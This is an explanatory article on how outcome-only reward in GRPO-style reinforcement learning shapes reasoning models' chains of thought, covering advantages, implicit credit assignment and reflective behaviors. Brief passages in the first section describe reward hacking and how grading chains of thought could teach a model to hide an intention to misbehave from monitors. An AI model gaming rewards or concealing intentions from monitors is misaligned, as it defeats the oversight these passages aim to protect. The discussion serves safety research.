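# What outcome-only reward strengthens in the chains of thought of reasoning models

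## Rewarding only the final answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. To build one, developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), which produces a base model. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a score on each attempt determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. OpenAI says in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that its o-series models learned in this way to think before answering and can produce a long internal chain of thought, the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. Developers often add other training between the two stages, such as imitation of worked solutions, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning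 directly to the base model.

Much of the published work is on mathematics, where the score often depends on the final answer alone. A program compares the answer with a stored solution and ignores the chain of thought. Training changes the chain of thought anyway, and researchers are still working out how this happens and which steps it strengthens. Most of their experiments used open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

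### The training loop

The model writes its response one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw based on those probabilities picks the next one, so the same question can produce different responses. A rollout is one complete response, including both the chain of thought and the answer. If the question is 17 × 24, the model might split 24 into 20 and 4 in one rollout, get 340 and 68, and answer 408. In another, it might get 64 for the second product and answer 404.

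Much of the research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each iteration, the training program makes a frozen copy of the current model and uses it to sample a group of rollouts for each question in a batch. It scores every rollout and converts the scores into advantages, which measure how well each rollout did relative to its group. Then it adjusts the live model's parameters to make the tokens in better rollouts more probable and those in worse rollouts less probable. It may make several adjustments from the same batch before it takes a fresh copy and new questions. GRPO limits how much the model changes with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy and a rule called clipping, which cuts off an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio.

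In the original algorithm, a separately trained network called the reward model supplied the scores, and the developers kept training it during the loop. Work on mathematics often replaces the reward model with a simple rule. The rule in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

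The loop as a whole pushes up one quantity, the expected reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it as

J = Σ p(τ) · R(τ)

where τ is a possible rollout, p(τ) its probability under the current model and R(τ) its reward, and the sum runs over all possible rollouts. The checker fixes R, so training can raise J only by moving probability from some texts to others. And since the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, making a rollout more likely means making its tokens more likely, each in the place where it occurred.

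### What the score covers

An outcome-only reward depends on the final answer, not the chain of thought. The rollout that ends in 408 gets 1, and the one that ends in 404 gets 0. A rollout that reached 408 through two mistakes that cancelled out would also get 1.

The alternative is a process reward, which scores individual steps. GRPO can use either. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that with an outcome reward, all tokens in a rollout share one normalized score, while with a process reward, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its step to the last. Suppose a grader approves the first two steps of a four-step solution and rejects the last two, and the normalized scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages for the four steps are then 0, −1, −2 and −1. The tokens of the faulty third step get the largest penalty, but those of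 the sound second step are penalized too, because this form of process reward also counts the scores of later steps.

Developers have practical reasons to score only the final answer. Comparing two numbers takes almost no compute, even across many rollouts. Scoring each step requires either people who can follow the mathematics or another model that reads every line. A grading model makes mistakes, and training will reinforce whatever exploits them. If it overrates confident prose, for example, the model being trained will learn to write confident prose. A comparison with a stored answer is much harder to game, because persuasive writing can't make a wrong answer match.

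This advantage is greatest for questions with one right answer. When the task is to repair software or operate inside a simulated computer network, the checker is a complicated program, and a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, addresses this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company regards keeping such hacks from earning reward as part of its first line of defence.

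The same guidelines recommend, for the sake of safety monitoring, that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a chain of thought may contain information that the rewards discourage a model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave, and that an automated monitor could catch it by reading the chain. If a grader penalized incriminating sentences in the chain, training could remove the sentences without removing the intention.

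A training run may not follow the guideline, though. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders (here, language models that score transcripts as part of the reward) had access to chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a commercial model's reward did not depend on its chain of thought. In experiments on open models, researchers write the reward themselves and can describe it exactly.

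### Eight rollouts, two correct

A raw score of 1 or 0 doesn't account for how hard the question was. A correct answer is unremarkable when the model nearly always gets the question right, so training needs an estimate of the expected reward for comparison. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a choice is the expected reward once the model has made that choice minus the expected reward just before it chose. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward at each position in the text. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) reports that the critic doubles memory and computation.

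GRPO has no critic. It compares each rollout with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two rollouts in a group of eight for 17 × 24 reach the correct answer, 408, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one, and the eight advantages sum to zero. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this formula, which divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by eight to get the variance. Code that divides by seven instead gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

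Every token in a rollout then receives the same number. In a correct rollout, the useful step of splitting 24 into 20 and 4 gets +1.73, and so do an opening "Okay, let's see" and the punctuation. Mishra and colleagues prove that the number doesn't depend on a token's position. No reward arrives before the end, so the total reward still to come is the same from every position. The group mean is also the same, because the program computes it once per group. The difference between the two is therefore the same for every token.

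The advantages change with the difficulty of the question. The table below gives them for groups of eight, with and without division by the standard deviation.

| Correct out of 8 | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout | Correct, mean subtracted only | Wrong, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
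| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large reward and a rare failure a large penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, since the standard deviation is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. Mishra and colleagues' claim that the signal fades on very easy and very hard questions seems to contradict this, but they analyze a version that subtracts the mean without the division, and they are describing the group as a whole. In their version, a lone correct rollout among eight still gets +0.88, while the average size of the advantage across all eight falls from 0.50 with four correct to 0.22 with one correct. With the division, that average falls proportionally less, from 1.00 to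 0.66.

In both versions, if all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. (The standard deviation is then also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns from questions it gets right only some of the time, which Mishra and colleagues call a natural curriculum. A question that the model never solves in any sampled rollout cannot contribute, however often it comes up.

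Larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, and they give a steadier estimate of the mean. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small Nvidia model, on the GSM8K set of mathematics problems with groups of two, four and eight rollouts. Accuracy rose faster with larger groups. However, they found that the gradient, the combined direction in which the rollouts push the parameters, had an effective rank of about two at every group size, meaning roughly two independent directions of movement. Two rollouts cannot supply more than that, but groups of eight could have supplied up to seven. This suggests that extra rollouts mostly sharpen the contrast between right and wrong texts, though the experiment covered only one small model and one dataset, so the finding may not generalize.

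### Measuring the result

The simplest measure of a trained model is pass@1, the share of problems it solves with a single rollout, usually averaged over several tries. Pass@k is the share it solves with at least one of k rollouts. The two can rank models differently. For example, suppose a test has two problems, and model A always solves the first and never the second. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. If model B solves each problem a quarter of the time, its pass@1 is only 25%, but the chance that all eight attempts at a problem fail is 0.75^8, or about 10%, so its pass@8 is about 90%.

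Researchers commonly estimate pass@k from more than k rollouts. In the group above, two of the eight rollouts are correct. Of the 28 possible pairs of rollouts, 15 contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 for that problem is 13/28, or 46%.

Pass@1 is closer to what a user gets. Pass@k is a rough estimate of what the model can solve, and it becomes rougher as k grows, because more attempts allow more lucky guesses, and a lucky guess counts as much as a sound solution. Neither measure depends on the content of the chain of thought.

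A rise in pass@1 can thus come from different changes in the steps. For example, a base model might recheck a calculation in 10 of every 100 rollouts and repair a mistake in 3 of them. Training could make the habit more frequent, so that the model checks in 40 rollouts and repairs a mistake in 12. This is amplification, a rise in the frequency of something the base model already did. Training could instead make the habit more effective, so that the model still checks in 10 rollouts but repairs a mistake in 7. Or training could create the habit in a base model that never rechecked.

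Creation is the hardest of these to establish. A behavior that occurs in 3% of rollouts has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, so a researcher who sees no checking in 100 base-model rollouts can be fairly confident only that its rate is below about 3%. Sampling thousands of rollouts may show that the base model already checked occasionally. Checking can also become both more frequent and more effective, and separating these changes requires counting the checks and tracking whether and how each one changed the answer.

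Any of these changes must come from the loop described above, which applies the same +1.73 to a correct rollout's decisive step and its filler. Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO assigns credit between rollouts but not within them. Training never scores individual steps, so why do some become more common than others?

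## How one score for the whole answer favors some steps over others

Training favors some steps over others, even though no step gets its own score, because it adds up the updates from many rollouts. This effect is called implicit credit assignment. Within one correct rollout, a useful check and a filler phrase get the same credit. Over thousands of rollouts, the check appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so training reinforces it overall. The filler is equally common in both, so its rewards and penalties cancel.

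### The expected push on a choice

At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Increasing one token's logit therefore makes that token more likely and every other token less likely.

Suppose for now that the model has a separate set of logits for every text it might have written so far. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives a formula for how a single rollout with advantage A changes the logits at each position. The chosen token's logit changes by (1 − its probability) × A, and every other token's logit changes by −(that token's probability) × A, with both scaled by a small constant, the learning rate. The changes sum to zero, so a correct rollout moves probability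 toward the tokens it contains and away from the alternatives, and a wrong rollout does the opposite.

The next step is to average these changes over all the rollouts that pass through the same point. Let P be the probability of one particular choice, Q the success rate after that choice, and V the success rate at that point, before the model has chosen. To keep the algebra short, use the raw reward of 1 or 0 in place of the advantage. Rollouts that make the choice contribute P × (1 − P) × Q to the average change in its logit. The share of rollouts that choose something else and succeed is V − P × Q, and these contribute −P times that share. The total is

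P(1 − P)Q − P(V − PQ) = P(Q − V)

Some rollouts never reach the point at all, so the full formula has one more factor:

expected push = chance of reaching the point × P × (Q − V)

The last factor is the advantage of the choice. The training program scored only whole answers and never measured this advantage, but averaging turned the scores into a comparison between choices.

This result is older than reasoning models and applies to any system that picks its actions through a softmax. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) states it as a lemma, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives another proof, and *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) derives it in a few lines.

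GRPO subtracts the group mean from the raw reward. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, point out that this mean is a sound estimate of the expected reward only at the start of a response and becomes biased later. For example, if the first half of a rollout has gone wrong, the chance of success is well below the group mean. This bias doesn't change the average push on later choices, because subtracting the same number from every reward lowers Q and V equally and leaves Q − V the same. Mishra and colleagues give the general argument that the baseline multiplies the gradient of the sum of all the options' probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1.

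Two details of GRPO change the size of the average push but not its direction. Because the group mean includes the rollout's own reward, the push in groups of eight is 7/8 of its full size. With rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others. Length normalization and clipping can cause more distortion, because they may favor some rollouts for reasons unrelated to success.

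### A model that sometimes checks its draft

Suppose a model has drafted an answer and can either check it or submit it. It checks with probability 0.2. It succeeds 60% of the time if it checks and 40% if it doesn't, so its overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. A real check takes many tokens, but for simplicity this example treats the decision as a single choice with its own logit. The table shows how each kind of rollout changes that logit, with 0.44 as the baseline and a learning rate of 1.

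| Rollout | Frequency | Advantage | Change in the logit of checking | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, correct | 0.12 | +0.56 | +0.448 | +0.054 |
| Checks, wrong | 0.08 | −0.44 | −0.352 | −0.028 |
| Doesn't check, correct | 0.32 | +0.56 | −0.112 | −0.036 |
| Doesn't check, wrong | 0.48 | −0.44 | +0.088 | +0.042 |

The contributions sum to +0.032, which matches the formula's 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.44). Because there are only two options, this also equals 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, the product of the probability of checking, the probability of not checking, and the 0.2 that a check adds to the success rate. Raw rewards give the same total, because correct rollouts with a check then contribute 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, correct rollouts without one contribute −0.32 × 0.2 = −0.064, and wrong rollouts contribute nothing.

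Suppose instead that the model checks with probability 0.001, and a check helps just as much as before. The expected push is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.0002, which is 160 times smaller. Only about one in 125 groups of eight rollouts would contain a check. If the probability is zero, the push is also zero, however useful checking would be. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but a probability of one in a trillion has the same effect in practice, since no rollout will contain the choice. The formula therefore predicts that outcome-only reward amplifies useful behavior that the base model already shows fairly often, but has little effect on useful behavior that it almost never shows.

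On average, outcome-only reward neither strengthens nor weakens a phrase that doesn't change the model's chance of success. If the model succeeds 44% of the time whether or not it writes "Okay, let's see", then Q equals V and the product is zero, no matter how common the phrase is.

But Q also depends on what the model tends to do next. Suppose the model sometimes writes "Wait" after its draft, and a check follows 90% of the time. The success rate after "Wait" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, well above 0.44, so training makes the word more common even though it computes nothing. The check then gets less credit than it would have without "Wait", because it only raises the success rate from 0.58 to 0.60. A word that reliably comes before a good step can therefore get most of the credit for that step.

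For the same reason, how much the reward strengthens or weakens a step depends on how well the current model can continue from it. An elegant approach has a low Q if the model usually fails to carry it out, and a logically flawed shortcut has a high Q if it usually leads to the right answer. The formula doesn't account for whether a step is valid, so any proof that outcome-only reward favors valid chains of thought has to assume that valid steps lead to the right answer more often than invalid ones.

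### One rollout and the average over many

The formula is consistent with the theorem by Mishra and colleagues that every token in a rollout gets the same credit. The theorem describes the update from one rollout, while the formula describes the average update over many. In the table, every token in a correct rollout has an advantage of +0.56, as the theorem requires, but the average update still favors checking because the rollouts differ in whether they contain a check.

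Mishra and colleagues call uniform credit a failure and conclude that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step in a chain matters. They also suggest that GRPO reinforces successful texts as whole templates, which might explain why trained models can reproduce good patterns of reasoning but struggle to recombine them. They didn't test that explanation, and it doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The theorem shows that one rollout contains very little information about its own steps, so learning takes many rollouts.

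In the checking example, a single rollout changes the logit of checking by anything from −0.352 to +0.448. The standard deviation of the change is about 0.20, six times the expected change of 0.032. Averaged over eight rollouts, the change would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. It takes about 160 rollouts for the standard error of the average to fall to half the expected change. Subtracting the baseline doesn't affect the expected change, but without it, this would take about 350 rollouts.

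Long chains of thought make this worse. In *OPPO*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) consider a response in which only a few tokens determine the outcome, such as the choice of strategy or a key piece of algebra. They calculate that if 10 tokens out of 500 are decisive, uniform credit weakens the signal at those tokens to 2% of its strength. The other 490 tokens get updates that average to zero but add noise.

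Even without noise, rare behavior grows slowly. If training made the exact expected update at every step, raising the rate of checking from 0.1% to 20% would take about 77 times as long as raising it from 20% to 80%. For most of the rise to 20%, there would be almost no visible change. A researcher who stopped the run early might conclude that the model couldn't learn to check.

The formula also assumed separate logits for every text, but a real network computes all its logits from the same parameters, so an update at one point changes the probabilities at many others. Learning depends on this spillover, because a long text almost never occurs twice, and what the model learns from one check has to carry over to the next. However, the spillover can also do harm. Suppose checking raises the success rate by 20 points on half the questions and lowers it by 10 points on the other half, where the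 model tends to abandon correct drafts. The average effect is +5 points, so if the network can't distinguish the two kinds of question, training makes checking more common on both. A useless phrase can also become more common if the parameters that make checks likely happen to make the phrase likely too.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate V directly instead of relying on averaging. The credit for a token can then be the change in V from just before it to just after, called the temporal-difference error. In a correct rollout with a check, V starts at 0.44, rises to 0.60 when the model decides to check, and reaches 1 by the end. The decision gets +0.16, and the later tokens share +0.40. These credits sum to +0.56, which is the final reward minus the initial V, and Li and colleagues show that this equality holds for any rollout. GRPO would give the full +0.56 to every token,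 before dividing by the standard deviation.

This works only as well as the critic does. Shen and colleagues explain that the temporal-difference error is unbiased when the critic is exact, but that the errors of an imperfect critic carry over into the model's training, usually in exchange for less noise. According to Parthasarathi and colleagues, language models are a hard case because the critic has to be accurate at every token although the only reward comes at the end, and it has to catch up with a model that is already competent when reinforcement learning begins. Researchers can avoid training a critic by sampling several new continuations from each intermediate point and counting how many succeed, but this takes far more computation.

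### Rollouts that begin the same way

Some of the averaging already happens inside a single GRPO group. Suppose three of the eight rollouts for 17 × 24 begin with the same words, "Split 24 into 20 and 4", and these three include the only two correct ones. The shared words get +1.73 twice and −0.58 once, an average of +0.96. They would have the same advantage if the step had its own score of 2/3, the success rate of the rollouts that start with it.

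Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this holds in general. When several rollouts share an opening, each token in it follows the same text, so its gradient is the same in every rollout and the rollouts' advantages add up. The total equals the number of rollouts with that opening times the advantage of their mean reward. GRPO with an outcome-only reward is therefore mathematically equivalent to GRPO with a process reward that scores each shared opening by the mean reward of the rollouts that continue it. The proof assumes one update per batch, so that clipping never applies, and equal weight for every token in the group.

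Sullivan and Koller trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. Some rollouts shared an opening in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six and in all 1,100 groups of 36. The overlap grew during training, both in the share of tokens it covered and in the number of branching points.

The first of these findings is weaker than it sounds, because two rollouts count as overlapping if they share just their first token, and reasoning models tend to begin in much the same way. Once two rollouts differ by one token, nothing after that point counts as shared, even if both make the same check 300 tokens later. The hidden process reward is therefore real but concentrated near the start of the response. Credit for later steps depends on the slower averaging over many groups and on the network responding similarly to similar texts.

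Sullivan and Koller consider the hidden scores partly flawed. In one of their examples, the best rollout in a group of six shares its first three tokens with two rollouts that earned no reward. The mean reward of these three rollouts is below the group's mean, so training makes the shared tokens, and therefore the best answer, less likely. Because three rollouts contain the tokens, this effect is three times as strong as it would be if only one did.

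They tested how serious this can be with GPT-2-small, an early and very small language model, which had to choose left or right four times in a row. One path earned +1. In one setup, every other path with the same first move earned −1, and all paths with the opposite first move earned +0.7. Models trained with GRPO found the best path early in training but then abandoned it, and by the last 50 training steps they never took it. The expected-push formula predicts this. If the model chooses at random, the first move on the best path earns an average of −0.75, because seven of the eight paths that start with it earn −1, so an update that follows the average pushes the model away from that move.

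Sullivan and Koller's remedy, λ-GRPO, divides the credit for each token by the number of rollouts that share it. In the experiment with four choices, models trained this way took the best path about 75% of the time. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, and λ-GRPO beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. Many of the differences are within the margin of error and some of the tests are small, so these results are less convincing than the four-choice experiment. Dividing by the number of rollouts also weakens P, the factor in the formula that makes common behavior grow fastest. A method like this might help rare behavior catch up, but Sullivan and Koller didn't measure that.

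### A proof that needs short examples

A push toward better choices doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a complete method of reasoning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that it can lead one very simple network to learn a complete method for one simple task.

The input lists the links of two separate chains of points, in any order, and names a starting point on one of them. The model has to find the last point of that chain. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward of 1 if it has ended on the right one. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task in a single step, so the model needs a chain of thought. It gets the same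 outcome-only reward whether it goes straight to the end of the right chain or moves back and forth along the chain any number of times first.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer without the usual softmax in its attention. It assumes that training follows the exact average gradient, without sampling noise, and changes only one of the network's two matrices. Most important, the model must be somewhat more likely to step forward than backward when training begins. Ran-Milo and colleagues present this tendency as the minimal competence that pretraining supplies.

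Under these assumptions, enough training makes forward steps as close to certain as desired at every point of the walk. The time this takes grows with the square of the chain length. The skill carries over to starting points farther from the end than any in the training examples. The model also learns to walk directly rather than wander, although both can earn full reward. A plausible reason is that a step backward leaves more steps to go, and so more chances to jump to the wrong chain, which lowers the success rate.

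For the model to learn, a fixed share of the training examples must start close to the end of the chain. If every example requires walking at least some fixed fraction of the chain, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an untrained model never steps backward but has a 10% chance at each step of jumping to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Two steps from the end, its success rate is 90.5%, and one step forward raises it to 95%. Fifty steps from the end, its success rate is 50.26%, and one step forward raises it to 50.29%. Both steps are equally correct, but a later random jump will almost certainly wipe out the effect of the second. In short examples, a correct step raises the success rate enough for the model to learn it. The model can then use it in long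 examples because the step is the same everywhere.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, to solve systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. The reward depended on the final answer and on following the output format. They trained the model on different mixtures of problems and tested it on problems of complexity 15.

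| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Complexity 1 to 15, mixed evenly | 96.2% |
| Complexity 1 to 10, mixed evenly | 91.6% |

The model in the last row never trained on a problem as hard as the test problems, yet it did far better than the model trained only on problems that hard. A second model, pretrained on worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind, showed a similar pattern. At complexity 20, it scored 43.15% after training on hard problems only, 84.77% after training on the full mixture, and 78.68% after training on a mixture that stopped at complexity 17. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the same qualitative result.

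To test whether the gain came from the variety of the problems rather than their ease, the researchers then fixed the number of complexity levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget. Including easy problems still helped. Training only on very easy problems also failed, so the model needs some difficult ones.

The theorem describes training that stalls, but the model reached 52.9% accuracy. A pretrained model can evidently solve many of the hard problems without easy ones to learn from, and the theorem applies to much longer chains and a much weaker network. The experiments support the general mechanism, but they don't show that the theorem's conditions hold for large models. The researchers also had a language model annotate 100 correct solutions to a version with a single chain of variables. It judged that 98 traced the chain back and then computed the values in order.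 This fits the predicted preference for direct methods, although the annotation left out any indirect solutions that failed.

### Whether step scores would need less data

Although averaging is slow, long chains may not need a score for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that the difference between learning from outcomes and learning from step scores is smaller than most people assume. They prove that an ideal method needs no more data to learn from outcomes than from step scores, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

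Their main result concerns a fixed set of rollouts, each with one total reward. The method fits step scores whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, then passes them to any algorithm that uses step scores. This is a bit like working out the price of each item from receipts that show only totals, which is possible with enough receipts and enough variety in what people bought.

The data must be varied enough to cover every choice that the improved model would make in every situation, but it doesn't have to contain the improved model's complete rollouts. Suppose a task has 20 forks in a row, the rollouts in the data go left or right at random, and the best policy always goes left. Half the rollouts go left at any given fork, but only about one in a million goes left at all 20. If each fork is the same situation whatever turns came before it, Jia and colleagues' result requires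 only that the data cover going left at each fork separately.

It is less clear how much this helps with language models. In Mishra and colleagues' formulation, the situation is the entire text so far, so the last fork is a different situation for every route that leads to it. Covering every choice in every situation then requires covering every complete rollout, which makes the two kinds of coverage identical. The theorem still holds, but its large advantage disappears unless the model can treat many different texts as the same situation.

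Polynomial factors can also be large. In Jia and colleagues' bound, the number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many rollouts. This is an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be much lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, studies a related problem, training a verifier to recognize faulty reasoning. It estimates that for a chain of n steps, outcome scores require n/ln n times as many examples as step scores, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. A gap of that size is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem but would matter a great deal in practice.

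In reinforcement learning, a model also collects its own data, and whether it can learn efficiently from outcomes alone depends on the problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does so, provided that a manageable set of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But the paper constructs a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step scores as the number of features that determine the reward grows. Even a short problem can therefore be impractical to learn from outcomes if the total reward gives too little information about the reward for each step.

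None of these proofs is about GRPO. Chen and colleagues' algorithm deliberately tries options whose value is still uncertain, and GRPO has no such mechanism. Jia and colleagues suspect that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the outcomes. Researchers have improved on GRPO by distributing the same outcome rewards differently, which is some evidence for this view. Parthasarathi and colleagues weighted tokens by their position and gained more than 3 points on average over five mathematics benchmarks, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues estimated V from how much more likely each token became when a model could see the correct answer. They gained up to 6 points on AMC'23, though that test has only 40 problems.

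Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal process reward. This function is the same Q − V that appears in the expected push. If the only goal is a correct final answer, implicit credit assignment therefore gives a noisy version of the scores a perfect step grader would give. They build that goal into their theory by defining the outcome as the sum of the step scores. A teacher who marks a step as invalid in a solution with the right answer is scoring the step's validity, and more outcome data cannot substitute for that judgment.

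## Checking and backtracking before and after training

Researchers have tested the expected-push formula's prediction of amplification mainly on reflection, in which a model checks or revises what it has already written. Reflection drew wide attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, built from a 671-billion-parameter base model. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the chain of thought between the required markers, and it did not depend on what the chain of thought contained. Over 10,400 training steps, pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer.

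*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports that reflective words became five to seven times as frequent during training. Three people compiled the list of words, which includes "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "verify" and "check". The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work without being taught how.

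The word counts are weaker evidence than they appear. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model to the same 500 mathematics questions. The average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold increases. If the responses behind DeepSeek's word counts grew by a similar factor, reflective words became no more common per page. The spike in "wait" also came around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, a change to which the company attributes a jump in length and accuracy.

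Length is also a poor measure of reflection because the original GRPO favors long wrong answers whether or not they contain any checks. Liu and colleagues point out that it divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer.

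### Four behaviors and how to count them

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines four behaviors that depart from working straight through a problem. Later studies have widely reused its definitions.

| Behavior | What the model does | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result | "Let's verify this result by..." |
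| Backtracking | Drops an approach after finding an error | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaks the problem into smaller steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
| Backward chaining | Works back from the desired result | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." |

The researchers counted the behaviors using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each rollout, they prompted it with one question per behavior, along with examples, and it output the number of separate times the behavior occurred.

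Other studies have changed the list of behaviors or the unit of measurement. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses GPT-4o and replaces backward chaining with enumeration (working through all possible cases). *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) starts from a model that already backtracks in every response, so the paper reports each behavior as a share of all behaviors. Shares can move in the opposite direction to counts. Suppose a model backtracks ten times and verifies ten times per response, and training reduces these numbers to eight and four. Backtracking's share rises from 50% to 67%, even though the model backtracks less often.

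Liu and colleagues compared keyword counts with labels from a language model and found errors in both. In one response, the model described a procedure as "increase *k* and check again", which matched a keyword but wasn't a check of earlier work. In another, the model was looking for the largest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500, and it rejected 496 before accepting 492. GPT-4o-mini labeled this as self-reflection, but Liu and colleagues disagreed. Gandhi and colleagues might well have counted it as verification, since one of their examples is "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". Counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies use the same names for the behaviors.

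Liu and colleagues used a short list of phrases and counted a response only if both methods agreed. They left out "wait", the word DeepSeek had highlighted, because it produced too many false positives. Vocabulary also varied between model families. Qwen models often write "double-check", Llama models tend to write "think again", and DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate" in this test. A fixed list of words can therefore make one family look more reflective than another when only the phrasing differs.

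Even an accurate count of checks doesn't show whether they helped. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore uses a language model to label whether each step is a reflection and, if so, whether it merely affirms the reasoning before it.

### Reflection without reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tested six base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Nearly all of them reflected on their own reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha! I can use this" while solving a trigonometry problem and "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." while solving one about Pascal's triangle. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training amplified a behavior that was already there.

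The counts make reflection in base models look more common than it is. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and marked the question as reflective if at least one contained reflection. If a model reflected in 5% of its responses, about 34% of questions would be marked as reflective.

*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes two other attempts to reproduce R1-Zero's training. In one, researchers found reflection before training began. In the other, the trained model corrected itself in complex ways but never wrote that it was having an "aha moment". The humanlike phrasing and the ability to revise an answer can evidently occur separately.

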